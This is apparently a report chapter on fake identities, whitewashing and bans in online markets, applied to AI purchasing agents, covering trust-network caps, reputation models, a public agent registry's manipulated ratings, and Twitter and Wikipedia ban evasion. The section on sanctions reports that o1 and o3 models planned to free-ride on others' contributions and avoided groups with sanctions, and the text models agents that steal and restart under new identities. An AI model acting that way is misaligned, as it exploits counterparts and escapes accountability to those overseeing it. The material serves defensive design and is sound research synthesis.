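An attacker can create any number of identities that vouch for one another, but linking them to an honest member requires that member's trust. SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), two defences developed by Haifeng Yu and colleagues, rely on this. Each member follows random paths through the network of who knows whom, and accepts a newcomer whose paths cross their own. Paths that start among honest members seldom reach the fake identities because few links lead there. In a network of n honest members, SybilGuard admits on the order of √n × log n fakes for each link the attacker has with an honest member. SybilLimit reduces this to the order of log n. In a simulated network of a million members, SybilLimit admitted about 200 times fewer fakes than SybilGuard.

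Both systems need a network of genuine relationships, which friends on a social network have but a newly started purchasing agent doesn't. They also count identities, although the harm an attacker can do may not depend on how many it has. Later systems used trust networks to limit the combined effect of all the fake identities. Ostra limits unwanted messages, SumUp limits votes, and Bazaar limits fraud losses in online marketplaces.

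*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) applies this method to payments between agents. It caps the money at risk and allows any number of identities. Each agent extends trust to others in amounts of money, such as $10. When the wholesale company's agent wants to buy from an unfamiliar seller's agent, the payment goes through only if chains of trust lead from the buyer to the seller and have enough unused capacity to cover the price.

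The cap comes from the points where those chains cross from honest agents to dishonest ones:

money at risk at any moment ≤ total trust that honest agents extend to dishonest ones

If two honest agents each extend $10 of credit to a fraudster, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk. The fraudster can't raise that limit by creating four more identities that extend $1,000 to each other, because every payment from an honest buyer still has to pass through one of the two $10 links.

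When a payment goes through, the system sends the money and reserves the same amount of trust along the chain, so that no other payment can use it. If the buyer then reports a good result, the system releases the reserved trust and adds new trust directly from the buyer to the seller. A neutral report only releases the reserved trust. A bad report permanently destroys it, so a seller who cheats has less trust to exploit next time.

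A new seller starts with no trust and pays a non-refundable $50 to receive $50 of trust from a "TrustRoot", an agent that the design assumes is honest. If the seller cheats immediately and the buyers report it, the fraud brings in at most $50, which only recovers the fee. AgentValve therefore meets the deterrence condition for newcomers without identifying them. It still needs an authority to choose the TrustRoots, as Douceur's result suggests.

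Zhang, Luo and Kate tested AgentValve by adding up to 10,000 fake identities to a trust network. Under two simpler rules that based trust in sellers on their total good feedback, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes. Under AgentValve, it stayed at the original cap. The cap follows from the design, so the test mainly confirmed that the software works as intended.

The cap limits the money at risk at any one moment, but losses can add up over time. A patient fraudster can earn good reports with honest sales and then cheat on a larger scale. If buyers don't notice the fraud before the deadline, the system treats their silence as a neutral report and releases the trust for the seller to exploit again. A malicious buyer can also destroy trust between honest agents by filing false complaints. If chains can have up to ten links, the buyer can destroy up to $9 of trust for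 each dollar they have paid to honest sellers.

The protection also burdens honest newcomers. The researchers built a trust network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum payments and tried 100 purchases between randomly chosen pairs. Even with the most generous settings, only half went through, mostly because the parties had too little trust between them. Nearly all went through in larger, denser simulated networks. Processing a common payment cost only about $0.04 to $0.21.

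### Google's identity checks for Android developers

Android users can sideload apps, meaning install them from outside Google's store. When Google takes down a harmful app, its developer can publish another under a new name. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, announced that Google would require developers to verify their identities, mainly to slow these repeat offenders. Google had found over 50 times more malware from sideloading sources on the internet than on Google Play. Frey compares the new rule to an airport identity check, which is separate from bag screening, and Google still scans apps for malware.

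Google's Android developer verification rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, starting with seven app stores. Google will extend it to other countries and other sources of apps from January 2027. Registered apps already account for more than 99% of installations worldwide, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). That figure shows wide coverage but not whether banned developers have stopped returning.

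Google left two ways around the check. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps through a deliberately inconvenient process (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Students and hobbyists can open an account without paying a fee or showing identification, but can share their apps with only 50 devices. A banned developer could easily open another such account. For these accounts, Google relies on limiting the damage each identity can do, much as AgentValve does. Whether 50 devices is low enough depends on the crime, since emptying a few bank accounts could still be very profitable.

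Google Play has required verification since 2023, so it offers a longer record. Google banned 333,000 developer accounts that year, 158,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. Bans fell by 76% from 2023 to 2025, while the number of blocked apps fell by only 23%, from 2.28 million to 1.75 million. This would be expected if accounts had become harder to replace and offenders were submitting more apps from each one. But Google also introduced AI into its reviews and added other checks during those years, and it may have changed its criteria for banning accounts. Some offenders may also have moved elsewhere. In 2025, Google's scanner found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside the store, where developers did not yet have to verify their identities.

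## Reputation when an agent can start again

A selling agent with years of good ratings attracts orders that a newcomer wouldn't, and its owner loses those orders by abandoning the agent's identity. Reputation can therefore discourage whitewashing even where a new identity is free. But it does so only if customers treat newcomers, including honest ones, worse than established sellers.

### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

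*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates the harm done when people can start again under a new name. It covers internet forums and auction sites, where a banned user could return with a few keystrokes. In one of its cases, a woman invented an eating disorder to win sympathy from an online support group. When the group expelled her, she joined one for survivors of sexual abuse, and then another.

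Their analysis uses a repeated game. In each period, players are paired at random, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2, while the cooperator loses 1. At the end of each period, a share α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each identifier has done, but any player can take a new identifier for free, and nobody can tell a returning cheat from a real newcomer.

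If players had to keep their identifiers, they could deter cheating by cooperating with everybody except those who broke this rule in the previous period. A cheater would gain 1 and then lose 2 in the next period, unless they left first. When new identifiers are free, the rule fails because the cheater can return as a newcomer and everybody cooperates with them again.

The players could instead agree to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats. In theory this threat deters everyone, but a single malicious player or mistyped key would end all cooperation, and in a large group someone makes a mistake in almost every period.

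What does work is for newcomers to pay dues. Established players sometimes cheat a newcomer, who has to cooperate anyway, and a player who cheats and returns under a new name has to pay again. In a large group where mistakes are rare, Friedman and Resnick's results simplify to:

share of meetings in which an established player must cheat a newcomer = 1 ÷ [(1 − α)(2 − α)]

average earnings per period = 1 − α ÷ (2 − α)

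If a tenth of the players leave each period, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, and average earnings fall from 1 to about 0.95. If a fifth leave, the figures are 69% and 0.89. Distrust therefore lowers earnings more where participants come and go quickly, as agents may. An agent whose owner creates it for a single task has no later dealings to protect, so its own reputation can't restrain it.

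Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better if the group is large, mistakes happen and α is below 0.3. Established players have to earn enough more than newcomers that nobody wants to start again. Transferring money from newcomers to established players creates that gap with the least waste. Restricting newcomers to small orders wastes more because nobody gains what the newcomers lose. On eBay, new sellers may have to accept lower prices. When people traded playing cards online, the trader without a record had to send their card first. The wholesale company's new purchasing agent might have to pay in advance for its first orders.

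An entry fee can replace the bad treatment of newcomers. The fee need not be wasted, because the operator can share it among existing users. But it works poorly when some users are much richer than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones, so a fee high enough to stop the rich from cheating keeps the poor out.

Friedman and Resnick prefer a remedy that resembles proof of personhood. A trusted intermediary issues each person at most one identifier for each "arena", which might be one auction site or a whole family of support groups. Participants distrust anyone without one, so honest people use theirs, and newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment until they earn trust. The intermediary doesn't need to know which identifier belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the cryptography to signing a sealed envelope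 that contains carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the identifier inside without the intermediary ever reading it.

In a wider arena, a bad record follows the offender to more places, but the arena also links more of an honest person's activities. Like proof of personhood, the scheme limits people rather than programs, and offenders can still borrow someone else's identity.

### When a good reputation is worth destroying

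In Friedman and Resnick's game, every meeting is worth the same. But a real seller with a good reputation receives more and larger orders, and so can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds an economic model of agent markets around this effect.

In this model, an agent's reputation consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The level is the agent's average rating. The maturity measures how much recent evidence supports that rating, since a perfect score from three customers is less reliable than the same score from three thousand. Customers entrust more business to an agent when either number rises. In each period, the agent can serve them honestly for a fee or steal part of what they have entrusted to it. If it steals, it can then start again under a new identity or continue under the damaged one.

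For an agent that considers only the current period, stealing pays if:

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Share of the entrusted business that the agent can steal | 0.5 |
| f | Fee for honest service, per dollar of business | 0.05 |
| κS | Stake that the agent forfeits if it steals, per dollar of business | 0 at first |
| a | Cost of locking up each dollar of stake for one period, such as lost interest | 0.02 |
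| v | Business entrusted to the agent in one period | $100 |
| κR | Cost of returning to business after the theft | $1 |

Without a stake, the left side is 0.45 × 100 − 1 = 44, so stealing pays. The agent would earn $5 by honest work and $49 by theft. Setting the left side to zero gives the stake at which the two are equal:

κS = (θ − f − κR/v) ÷ (1 − a) = (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.01) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.45

The agent would therefore have to deposit about $45 for every $100 of business it handles. Raising the cost of starting again from $1 to $10 would lower the required deposit only to about $36. The condition also leaves out the cost of doing honest work well, so the true threshold is somewhat higher.

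#### Counting future income

An agent that plans ahead also considers the future fees it would lose by stealing. Suppose that a dollar earned next period is worth β dollars today. If reputations change very slowly, honest business is worth f × v ÷ (1 − β). With β at 0.95, earning the $5 fee every period is worth $100 today, well above the $49 from theft. With β at 0.85, it is worth only $33, so theft is more profitable.

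A better reputation doesn't always make an agent more honest, because it increases both the agent's future fees and the amount it can steal. In this slow-changing case without a stake, the temptation grows with reputation whenever θ(1 − β) is larger than f, which in the example means whenever β is below 0.9.

The comparison so far assumes that a new identity attracts no business. If each new identity instead immediately attracts more than about $7 of business, or 7% of what the old one handled, then by the same formulas, with β at 0.95, the agent does better by stealing and restarting every period. Reputation therefore restrains a patient agent only while newcomers receive very little trust, much as Friedman and Resnick found.

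Gatta and colleagues also compared a forced restart with a bad rating on the existing account. An agent that gets a bad rating keeps its long record and some of its business, so a forced restart destroys more value and deters more. When they solved the model numerically, a forced restart generally left fewer combinations of level and maturity at which stealing was worthwhile. Revoking an established identity can therefore hurt its owner even if a new one is free, though the owner of a throwaway identity loses almost nothing.

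#### Stakes alongside reputation

In their numerical examples, θ was 0.7, f was 0.06, and returning cost 5% of the business that an agent with a perfect record handles in one period. In one set, reputations changed slowly and β was 0.9. Their formula implies that, without a stake, the agent would stay honest until its business reached about 45% of the maximum and would then steal. A stake of at most 0.3 was enough to remove every case in which stealing was profitable. The one-period condition alone would have required a stake of about 0.61, so the prospect of future fees roughly halved the stake needed.

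Honest agents forgo interest on their stake, which makes each order less profitable, and Gatta and colleagues show that agents respond by putting less effort into quality. When locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can increase the temptation to steal for agents with the best reputations. In the slow-changing case, though, a larger stake never made an otherwise honest agent steal. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft, and suggest paying interest on it.

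These results are all theoretical. In the model, every theft damages the thief's reputation at once, which is optimistic given how long certificate authorities took to act on signed malware. Ratings in the model also reflect the quality of the agent's work, but a study of an agent registry in use suggests that real ratings often don't.

### Ratings on a public agent registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public databases that no single organisation controls. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May.

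The standard defines three registries. The first gives each agent an identity token that links to a file describing the agent. Owners can transfer these tokens, so a buyer can acquire an identity that already has a good record. The second registry stores ratings. Anyone except an agent's registered owner and operators can rate it, and a rating doesn't require a purchase. The third is meant for independent checks of agents' work, but it was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

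| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents that keep a rating without the flagged reviewers | 1,312 (84%) | 954 (22%) | 3,770 (13%) |

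Most of the registered identities were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. The same stock description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. Some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out to users later, so a placeholder isn't necessarily dishonest. But the 173,473 registrations are a poor measure of how many agents were in business.

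#### The price of a false rating

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this but would not stop people from inflating scores. Among agents rated on a 100-point scale, the typical one needed one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90.

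On Base, that rating would cost about a quarter of a cent. The median agent with traceable payments had received 70 cents, about 259 times as much. Manipulation was therefore cheap compared with the income at stake, but that income was tiny, so these figures can't show how people would behave in a market with enough money to attract serious attacks.

At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that agents there use. Even a stated proof of payment was little evidence of a real transaction, because nobody verified it. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that included one came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without any evidence.

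#### How reliable the Sybil flags are

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose blockchain accounts traced back to the same original source of funds. A shared source is a sensible clue that accounts are Sybils, but not proof. The method could flag honest reviewers, because an exchange or a registration platform may provide the first funds for many unrelated people. It could also miss a careful attacker who funds each account from a different source. The researchers had no list of known Sybils, so they could not measure either error.

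The behaviour of some large groups of reviewers supports the suspicion. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who posted 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the ratings on that blockchain. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterwards.

Some of the false ratings were unfavorable. Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Much of the activity may have come from programs that rate agents in bulk rather than to promote a particular one. If the flags are right, only about 18% of rated agents across the three blockchains had any genuine rating.

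The study shows that reputation would do little to stop dishonest agents from returning under new names, though it didn't track whether any did. Reputation deters theft only if a new identity attracts little business, and here an owner could give a new identity a perfect score for a few cents or less. An agent might also escape a bad score by moving to another blockchain, since the scores of 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base were essentially unrelated.

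Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry verify a payment before it accepts a rating, use medians, and limit the combined influence of accounts with the same source of funds. They also suggest that reviewers put up a stake and lose it if someone successfully disputes the rating. These measures would make a new reputation slower and more expensive to build, including for honest newcomers.

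### Why one score for everybody invites fake identities

A better formula for calculating reputation can't fully solve the problem. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric reputation system is sybilproof. A system is sybilproof if nobody can improve their standing by creating fake identities. The computer scientist Jonathan Traupman explains that a system is symmetric if the scores would stay the same after everybody swapped names. Such a system considers only the pattern of ratings and gives no participant special trust.

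When an agent's score depends only on the pattern of ratings around it, an attacker can build a fake copy of the whole network, in which invented agents rate one another exactly as the real ones do. The attacker then controls a copy of the best-rated agent, which receives the same score as the original.

A system can avoid this result by calculating scores from a particular participant's point of view, as AgentValve does when it follows chains of trust from a buyer to a seller. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which such scores are sybilproof. But a seller then no longer has one rating that everybody can use.

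Sybilproofness also doesn't prevent whitewashing. The proof concerns a fixed network at one moment, but a fraudster can earn trust honestly, cheat, and then start again under a new identity. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) note that established systems such as EigenTrust, which combines members' ratings into a global score, assume that identities are fairly stable. They propose tying each agent's identity to its code and to the user responsible for it, so that a bad record would be harder to leave behind.

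### Does a sanction deter the model or its principal?

The theories above assume a player who wants future income. When an AI agent sells a service, that income usually goes to its principal. The language model that runs the agent may have no information about the agent's earlier identities, and a penalty can influence its choices only if its training, instructions or memory include information about penalties. In several experiments, language-model agents could punish one another, and the results were mixed.

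In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models played a game in which each player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a pot that benefited everyone. In each round, they chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Members of the first group could spend tokens to reward or punish others after seeing the contributions. Because punishing someone used up the punisher's own tokens, each member would prefer somebody else to do it.

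*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that conventional models contributed 69% to 94% of their tokens, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models contributed only 27% to 63%. The reasoning models' written reasoning included plans to rely on others' contributions, and they often avoided the group with sanctions. These models are all old now, and newer ones may behave differently.

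*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated a similar experiment that researchers had first run with people. Punishment sustains cooperation among people in this game, but it didn't raise contributions among the AI agents, whatever the model's size. Agents that contributed more also received more punishment, which is the opposite of how a sanction needs to work. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to the punishment it gave in the next (correlations were between −0.13 and 0.12), so the agents hardly retaliated. Their contributions didn't rise either, which suggests that they learned little from being punished.

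Other experiments found sanctions more effective. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe one, Law in Silico, in which simulated crime fell when agents expected more severe punishment. In another, costly punishment helped a population of agents keep cooperating, but only with one of the models. Both results are consistent with those from the simulated town, where most agents committed fewer crimes when their prompts described a stricter regime. A model may respond to a penalty it reads about before acting, even if later punishment by other agents changes little.

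Arrangements that made cheating difficult did better than punishment. In the CoopEval test, contracts and mediators produced far more cooperation than repeated dealings or reputation. In a simulated marketplace of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade outperformed both costly sanctions and a court that checked complaints against a public record.

A supplier can't rely on deterring the model, because the supplier doesn't know what a stranger's agent has read about penalties or whether it has been told to ignore them. The principal is a better target, since it can change the agent's instructions or switch to another model. These experiments mostly punished the agents and included no principal with money to lose, so they can't show how well sanctions on principals work.

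## What bans on automated accounts have achieved

Social networks have spent years sanctioning owners who have money to lose. Spammers run thousands of automated accounts for profit, and when the platform closes them, the spammers open more. Most of these bots followed simple scripts, but after a ban their owners could give up or come back under another name, just as an AI agent's principal can.

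### How long spam accounts lasted on Twitter

*Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Thomas, Grier and colleagues, 2011) measured bans on Twitter, now called X, using 1.8 billion tweets collected from 32.9 million accounts between August 2010 and March 2011. When the researchers checked two weeks later, Twitter had suspended 1.1 million of the accounts, which had sent 80 million of the tweets. The researchers examined 100 of the suspended accounts by hand and found that 93 had been posting scams or unwanted advertising. Thomas (2013) gives a fuller account of the study in *The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse*.

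Twitter usually acted fast. In a sample of 100,000 spam accounts, 77% lasted no more than a day after their first tweet, and 92% no more than three days. The accounts fell into three groups:

| Share of accounts | Median life | Tweets sent |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 1 day | 5 on average |
| 34% | 3 days | Median of 98 |
| 10% | 7 days | Median of 97 |

The accounts that posted slowly survived more than twice as long as the fast ones but sent no more tweets in total. Few accounts lasted long enough to build an audience, and 89% had fewer than ten followers. To reach people beyond their followers, about half of that 89% addressed strangers by name, and another 17% attached their messages to popular topics.

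These lifetimes overstate how well Twitter policed spam, because they cover only the accounts it caught. When the researchers examined 200 accounts that Twitter had not suspended, 12 were clearly spammers. They estimated that Twitter had caught only 37% of spam accounts and missed about 1.9 million. The sample was small, so the true share caught could be from about a quarter to just over half.

Spam campaigns also continued after Twitter suspended some of their accounts. The largest used 124,000 accounts to send more than 14 million tweets over six months. Its operators had registered the accounts in bulk, sometimes months in advance. A smaller campaign used 848 accounts to advertise a single Amazon link before Christmas, and the link received 107,380 clicks. Whenever Twitter suspended some of these accounts, the operator activated others from a reserve, so the number in use stayed roughly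 constant.

Even a one-day delay in banning accounts let through much of the harm. In a sample of 20,000 spam links, 80% of clicks came within a day of the link appearing on Twitter. Some attacks were over almost as quickly. In December 2011, 25,860 fake accounts sent 440,793 tweets, about 17 each, into discussions of Russia's disputed parliamentary election. Most of the tweets came in two bursts on consecutive days. The attackers had bought accounts from the same kind of seller that supplied spammers.

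#### Filtering links instead

Twitter also filtered links by checking them against a Google blacklist of dangerous sites, but more than 80% of the dangerous sites that spammers posted appeared on Twitter before Google had listed them. Spammers could also disguise a listed address with a link-shortening service.

Blacklists and suspensions also tended to catch different kinds of accounts. In an earlier study that used blacklists to find spam, about 84% of the accounts sending it appeared to be hijacked from real people. The accounts Twitter suspended were mostly created by spammers, and only 8% of the links those accounts posted were on any major blacklist. Blocking the link is the better remedy for a hijacked account, because a ban also punishes its owner.

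Thomas describes a more thorough filter that did better, a prototype called Monarch that visited each link and classified the page behind it. It was right 91% of the time and wrongly flagged 0.87% of harmless links. Running it on 15 million links a day would have cost an estimated $22,751 a month, or about 5 cents per thousand links. It needed regular retraining, and training it on email spam did little to help it detect spam on Twitter.

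### A purge of the sellers' stock

Suspending spam accounts one at a time left their suppliers in business. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013), researchers targeted the suppliers. With Twitter's permission, they bought about 120,000 accounts from 27 sellers over ten months but never posted from the accounts.

The median price was 4 cents an account, and sellers delivered 90% of orders within three days. If an account sent about 98 tweets before Twitter suspended it, its owner would recover the price by earning 0.04 cents a tweet. A ban that costs the owner 4 cents will deter almost nobody under the deterrence condition in the earlier section on re-entry.

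Sellers typically held accounts for about a month before selling them. Twitter detected spammers mainly by their behavior, so it had little evidence against an account while it was unused. It eventually suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed dormant. Sellers advertised an account's age because Twitter required stronger evidence before suspending an older one.

But the sellers had registered their accounts with software, which left patterns. One seller's accounts might all have names built in the same way, such as a first name followed by the same number of random letters. The programs also skipped steps that people usually take after joining, such as looking at the tutorial, and used similar browser descriptions. One seller's software completed the registration form within a second. The researchers used these patterns to search a year of registrations and found several million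 matching accounts. In active months, the 27 sellers had registered 10–20% of the accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam.

Twitter then suspended about 95% of the sellers' accounts, including those they had not yet sold. Twitter received reinstatement requests for only 0.08% of the suspended accounts, and most of those requests were also fraudulent. The researchers later bought more accounts to find out what the suspensions had achieved. The last column of the table assumes a price of 4 cents and no refunds or replacements.

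| Time of purchase | Accounts bought | Already suspended on delivery | Cost per working account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the purge | 14,067 | 90% | 40 cents |
| Two weeks later | 6,879 | 54% | 9 cents |

After the purge, one seller complained that all of its stock was gone, and another temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. But prices did not rise noticeably, and within two weeks the sellers had registered new accounts that worked.

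Thomas concluded that lasting disruption would require making registration more expensive and finding a way to detect fake accounts as they register. Obstacles at registration helped a little. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost 56% more than those without. Twitter also made some applicants solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to be easy for people and hard for programs. The sellers failed 92% of the time, but their software kept retrying.

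### Why counting removals is misleading

Platforms now report far larger numbers of removals. Meta (2026) reported action against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. Removals rose by 59%, while the estimated share of fake accounts stayed about the same or rose slightly. Yearly totals also vary widely. Facebook removed 6.5 billion fake accounts in 2019, 2.62 billion in 2023 and 4.33 billion in 2024, according to PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*.

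A simple formula explains why removals say so little about success. If the number of fake accounts is steady, then:

fake accounts in use = new fake accounts per day × average lifetime in days

The number of accounts a platform removes mostly reflects how many accounts spammers create. If spammers create a million accounts a day and each lasts a day, about a million are in use at any time, and the platform removes a million a day. If the platform starts catching each account after an hour, only about 42,000 are in use at any time, but it still removes a million a day.

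Stopping fake accounts at registration can reduce the count of fake accounts in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, which leaves out the millions of attempts that the company says it blocks every day. The count also includes some harmless accounts classed as fake, such as a personal profile for a pet. The fall in Google's bans of Play developers since 2023 is just as hard to interpret.

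Meta (2026) told a committee of the UK Parliament that its systems had found 99.9% of the 1.1 billion accounts before any user reported them. That percentage covers only the accounts Meta acted on, so it does not show how many fake accounts Meta missed.

Three other measures are more useful. Prevalence, the share of active accounts that are fake, reflects how much abuse remains. An account's lifetime, together with how fast it acts, determines how much harm it can do. The rate at which banned offenders return indicates whether bans remove offenders or only their accounts. But a platform can't count returning offenders it doesn't recognise, so poor detection can make its bans look more effective than they are. Test purchases avoid this problem because researchers can check for themselves whether working accounts are still on sale.

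Meta acknowledges in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". After years of removals, the operators of the Russian propaganda campaign Doppelganger moved from one large operation to several smaller ones. Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell once they had aged. This suggests that stockpiling accounts is still worthwhile thirteen years after the Twitter purge.

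A ban can reduce the harm offenders do even if they move to another network. A 2021 study found that people banned from Twitter became more active on Gab, a smaller network, but lost much of their audience.

### Recognising users who return

Wikipedia has the most detailed public record of people returning after bans. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) used lists of accounts that moderators had traced to the same person or organisation. They found 32,661 pairs in which one account appeared after moderators had banned another. These pairs came from 8,551 offenders, an average of almost four known returns each.

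The median offender returned in less than five days. The new account typically lasted three and a half days before it was banned, compared with 18 days for the original, and made 6 edits instead of 15. However, 31.8% of the new accounts outlasted the old ones.

Returning users were recognizable mostly because they continued their earlier behavior. They often edited the same pages, used similar words and chose slightly similar usernames. Niverthi and colleagues trained simple statistical models on such clues, leaving out usernames because they are easy to change. The table gives most results as AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

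| When moderators would use the model | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When they ban an account | Will its owner return? | AUC of 0.78 |
| After a new account's third edit | Is this a banned user or an honest newcomer? | AUC of 0.85 |
| When they investigate a misbehaving account | Is this a banned user or an unrelated offender? | AUC of 0.90 |
| When they know a user has returned | Which of about 50 banned accounts was theirs? | Correct account in the top five 99.2% of the time |

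The last result is impressive, but the task was easier than the one moderators usually face because the correct account was always among the 50. Honest newcomers also greatly outnumber returning offenders, so an AUC of 0.85 is too low to justify automatic bans. Niverthi and colleagues recommend using the models only to help human moderators.

The study also includes only offenders whom moderators caught and banned a second time. It leaves out those who returned and behaved well, and those who returned unnoticed, who might be much harder to recognise. Niverthi and colleagues cite a 2020 figure from Reddit, a network of discussion forums, that its moderators identified only 10% of ban evaders.

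The new accounts that outlasted the old ones had more distinct usernames and used slightly fewer swear words, but they returned to the same pages even more than the less successful accounts did. Their owners had changed how they wrote but still wanted to influence the same articles. A language model can easily change its writing style, so an agent's goal may be a better clue to its identity than its wording.

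### How Wikipedia combines bans and filters

Wikipedia sanctions accounts and also checks individual edits, so it offers a direct comparison of the two approaches. Almost anyone can edit a page, and every page keeps its old versions, so an editor can undo a bad change with a click. Four of its defences handle different problems:

| Defence | When it acts | What it handles well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
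| Bot approval | Before a bot starts work | Honest operators whose bots might malfunction | People who run bots without asking |
| Edit filters | Before Wikipedia saves an edit | Known patterns of abuse, whoever is editing | New patterns, and false statements that look ordinary |
| Automatic reverts | Usually seconds after an edit | Obvious vandalism, even from a new account | Subtle errors and plausible lies |
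| Account blocks | After misconduct | Persistent offenders | First offences, and offenders who return unrecognised |

Anyone who wants to run a bot has to describe its task to a group of volunteers, who usually require a trial before approving the bot. The bot normally has its own account, so if it malfunctions, an administrator can block it without stopping the operator from editing. This works because honest operators want approval and can repair a faulty bot, but somebody who plans to vandalise pages has no reason to apply.

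Edit filters and automatic reverts can work without identifying the editor. ClueBot NG, a bot on the English-language Wikipedia, uses machine learning to score new edits and reverts those that are probably vandalism. It also warns the editor and can report repeat offenders to administrators, who decide whether to block them. Its assessments of individual edits therefore contribute to decisions about banning editors.

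Data from Niverthi and colleagues help explain why Wikipedia needs to act against both accounts and edits. Banned users who were not known to have returned had typically made only three edits within four hours. Much of the damage may already be done when an administrator blocks such an account, and reverting the edits matters more than banning the editor. Users who later evaded their bans had typically been active for 18 days and had edited seven pages. They also swore less, so a filter that looks for crude vandalism would be more likely to miss them, and somebody has to recognise what they are doing across many edits.

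ClueBot NG stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) compared those periods with normal operation and found that the typical time to revert an edit almost doubled without the bot. Human editors and other tools eventually removed the damage, but readers were exposed to it for longer. Administrators could still block accounts during the outages, so blocks alone did not make up for the bot's absence.

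The breakdowns show that automatic reverts added something to bans. Wikipedia has never stopped blocking accounts while keeping its filters, so there is no similar evidence of how much the bans themselves contribute. Damage is also easier to undo on Wikipedia. An editor can restore an old version of a page, but a supplier can't easily recover laptops it has already shipped.

### When bans worked, and whether they would work on agents

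Bans did the most damage when fake accounts shared a pattern that let the platform remove them all at once. Twitter could suspend the sellers' accounts in bulk, even ones that no spammer had used yet, because the sellers had registered them with the same few programs. Thomas warned that the method was suited to searching past registrations, since sellers could change their software once they knew how their accounts were being identified. The sellers had changed their patterns a few times during the study even without knowing this.

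AI agents could make such patterns harder to find. An agent can invent a different name and biography for each account, vary its timing and complete the tutorial. Meta reports that it can still use behaviour and technical traces to catch offenders who use AI, however convincing their messages are. As of August 2026, Meta had not seen offenders use autonomous agents extensively, and it expected defenders' advantage to be temporary.

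Honest agents can look like the old bots. In 2013, filling in a form within a second was good evidence of fraud, since few honest customers registered with software. The wholesale company's 200 purchasing agents might all register that way, with similar names and the same browser description. A platform that applied Twitter's old rules would probably ban them all. It would do better to let honest operators declare their agents, as Wikipedia does with bots, and then look for undeclared ones.

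The speed of a ban also matters more for agents. A Twitter bot that lasted three days sent only about 100 tweets, but an agent that makes ten requests a second could make 2.6 million in that time. A ban that took three days would contain the harm only if the service also limited how much a new identity could do. Twitter's suspensions limited spammers who needed followers in a similar way, because few accounts survived long enough to gain any.

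Some clues should remain useful because they depend on what the offender wants. About a tenth of the links in the 2011 study accounted for 59.5% of the spam tweets, even though the spammers kept changing accounts. A fraudster's agent can likewise use a new name for every order, but each order still needs a delivery address. If a new customer orders laptops to an address linked to an earlier fraud, the supplier can hold the order without knowing whether it comes from the same agent.

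## Bans on AI agents and the people behind them

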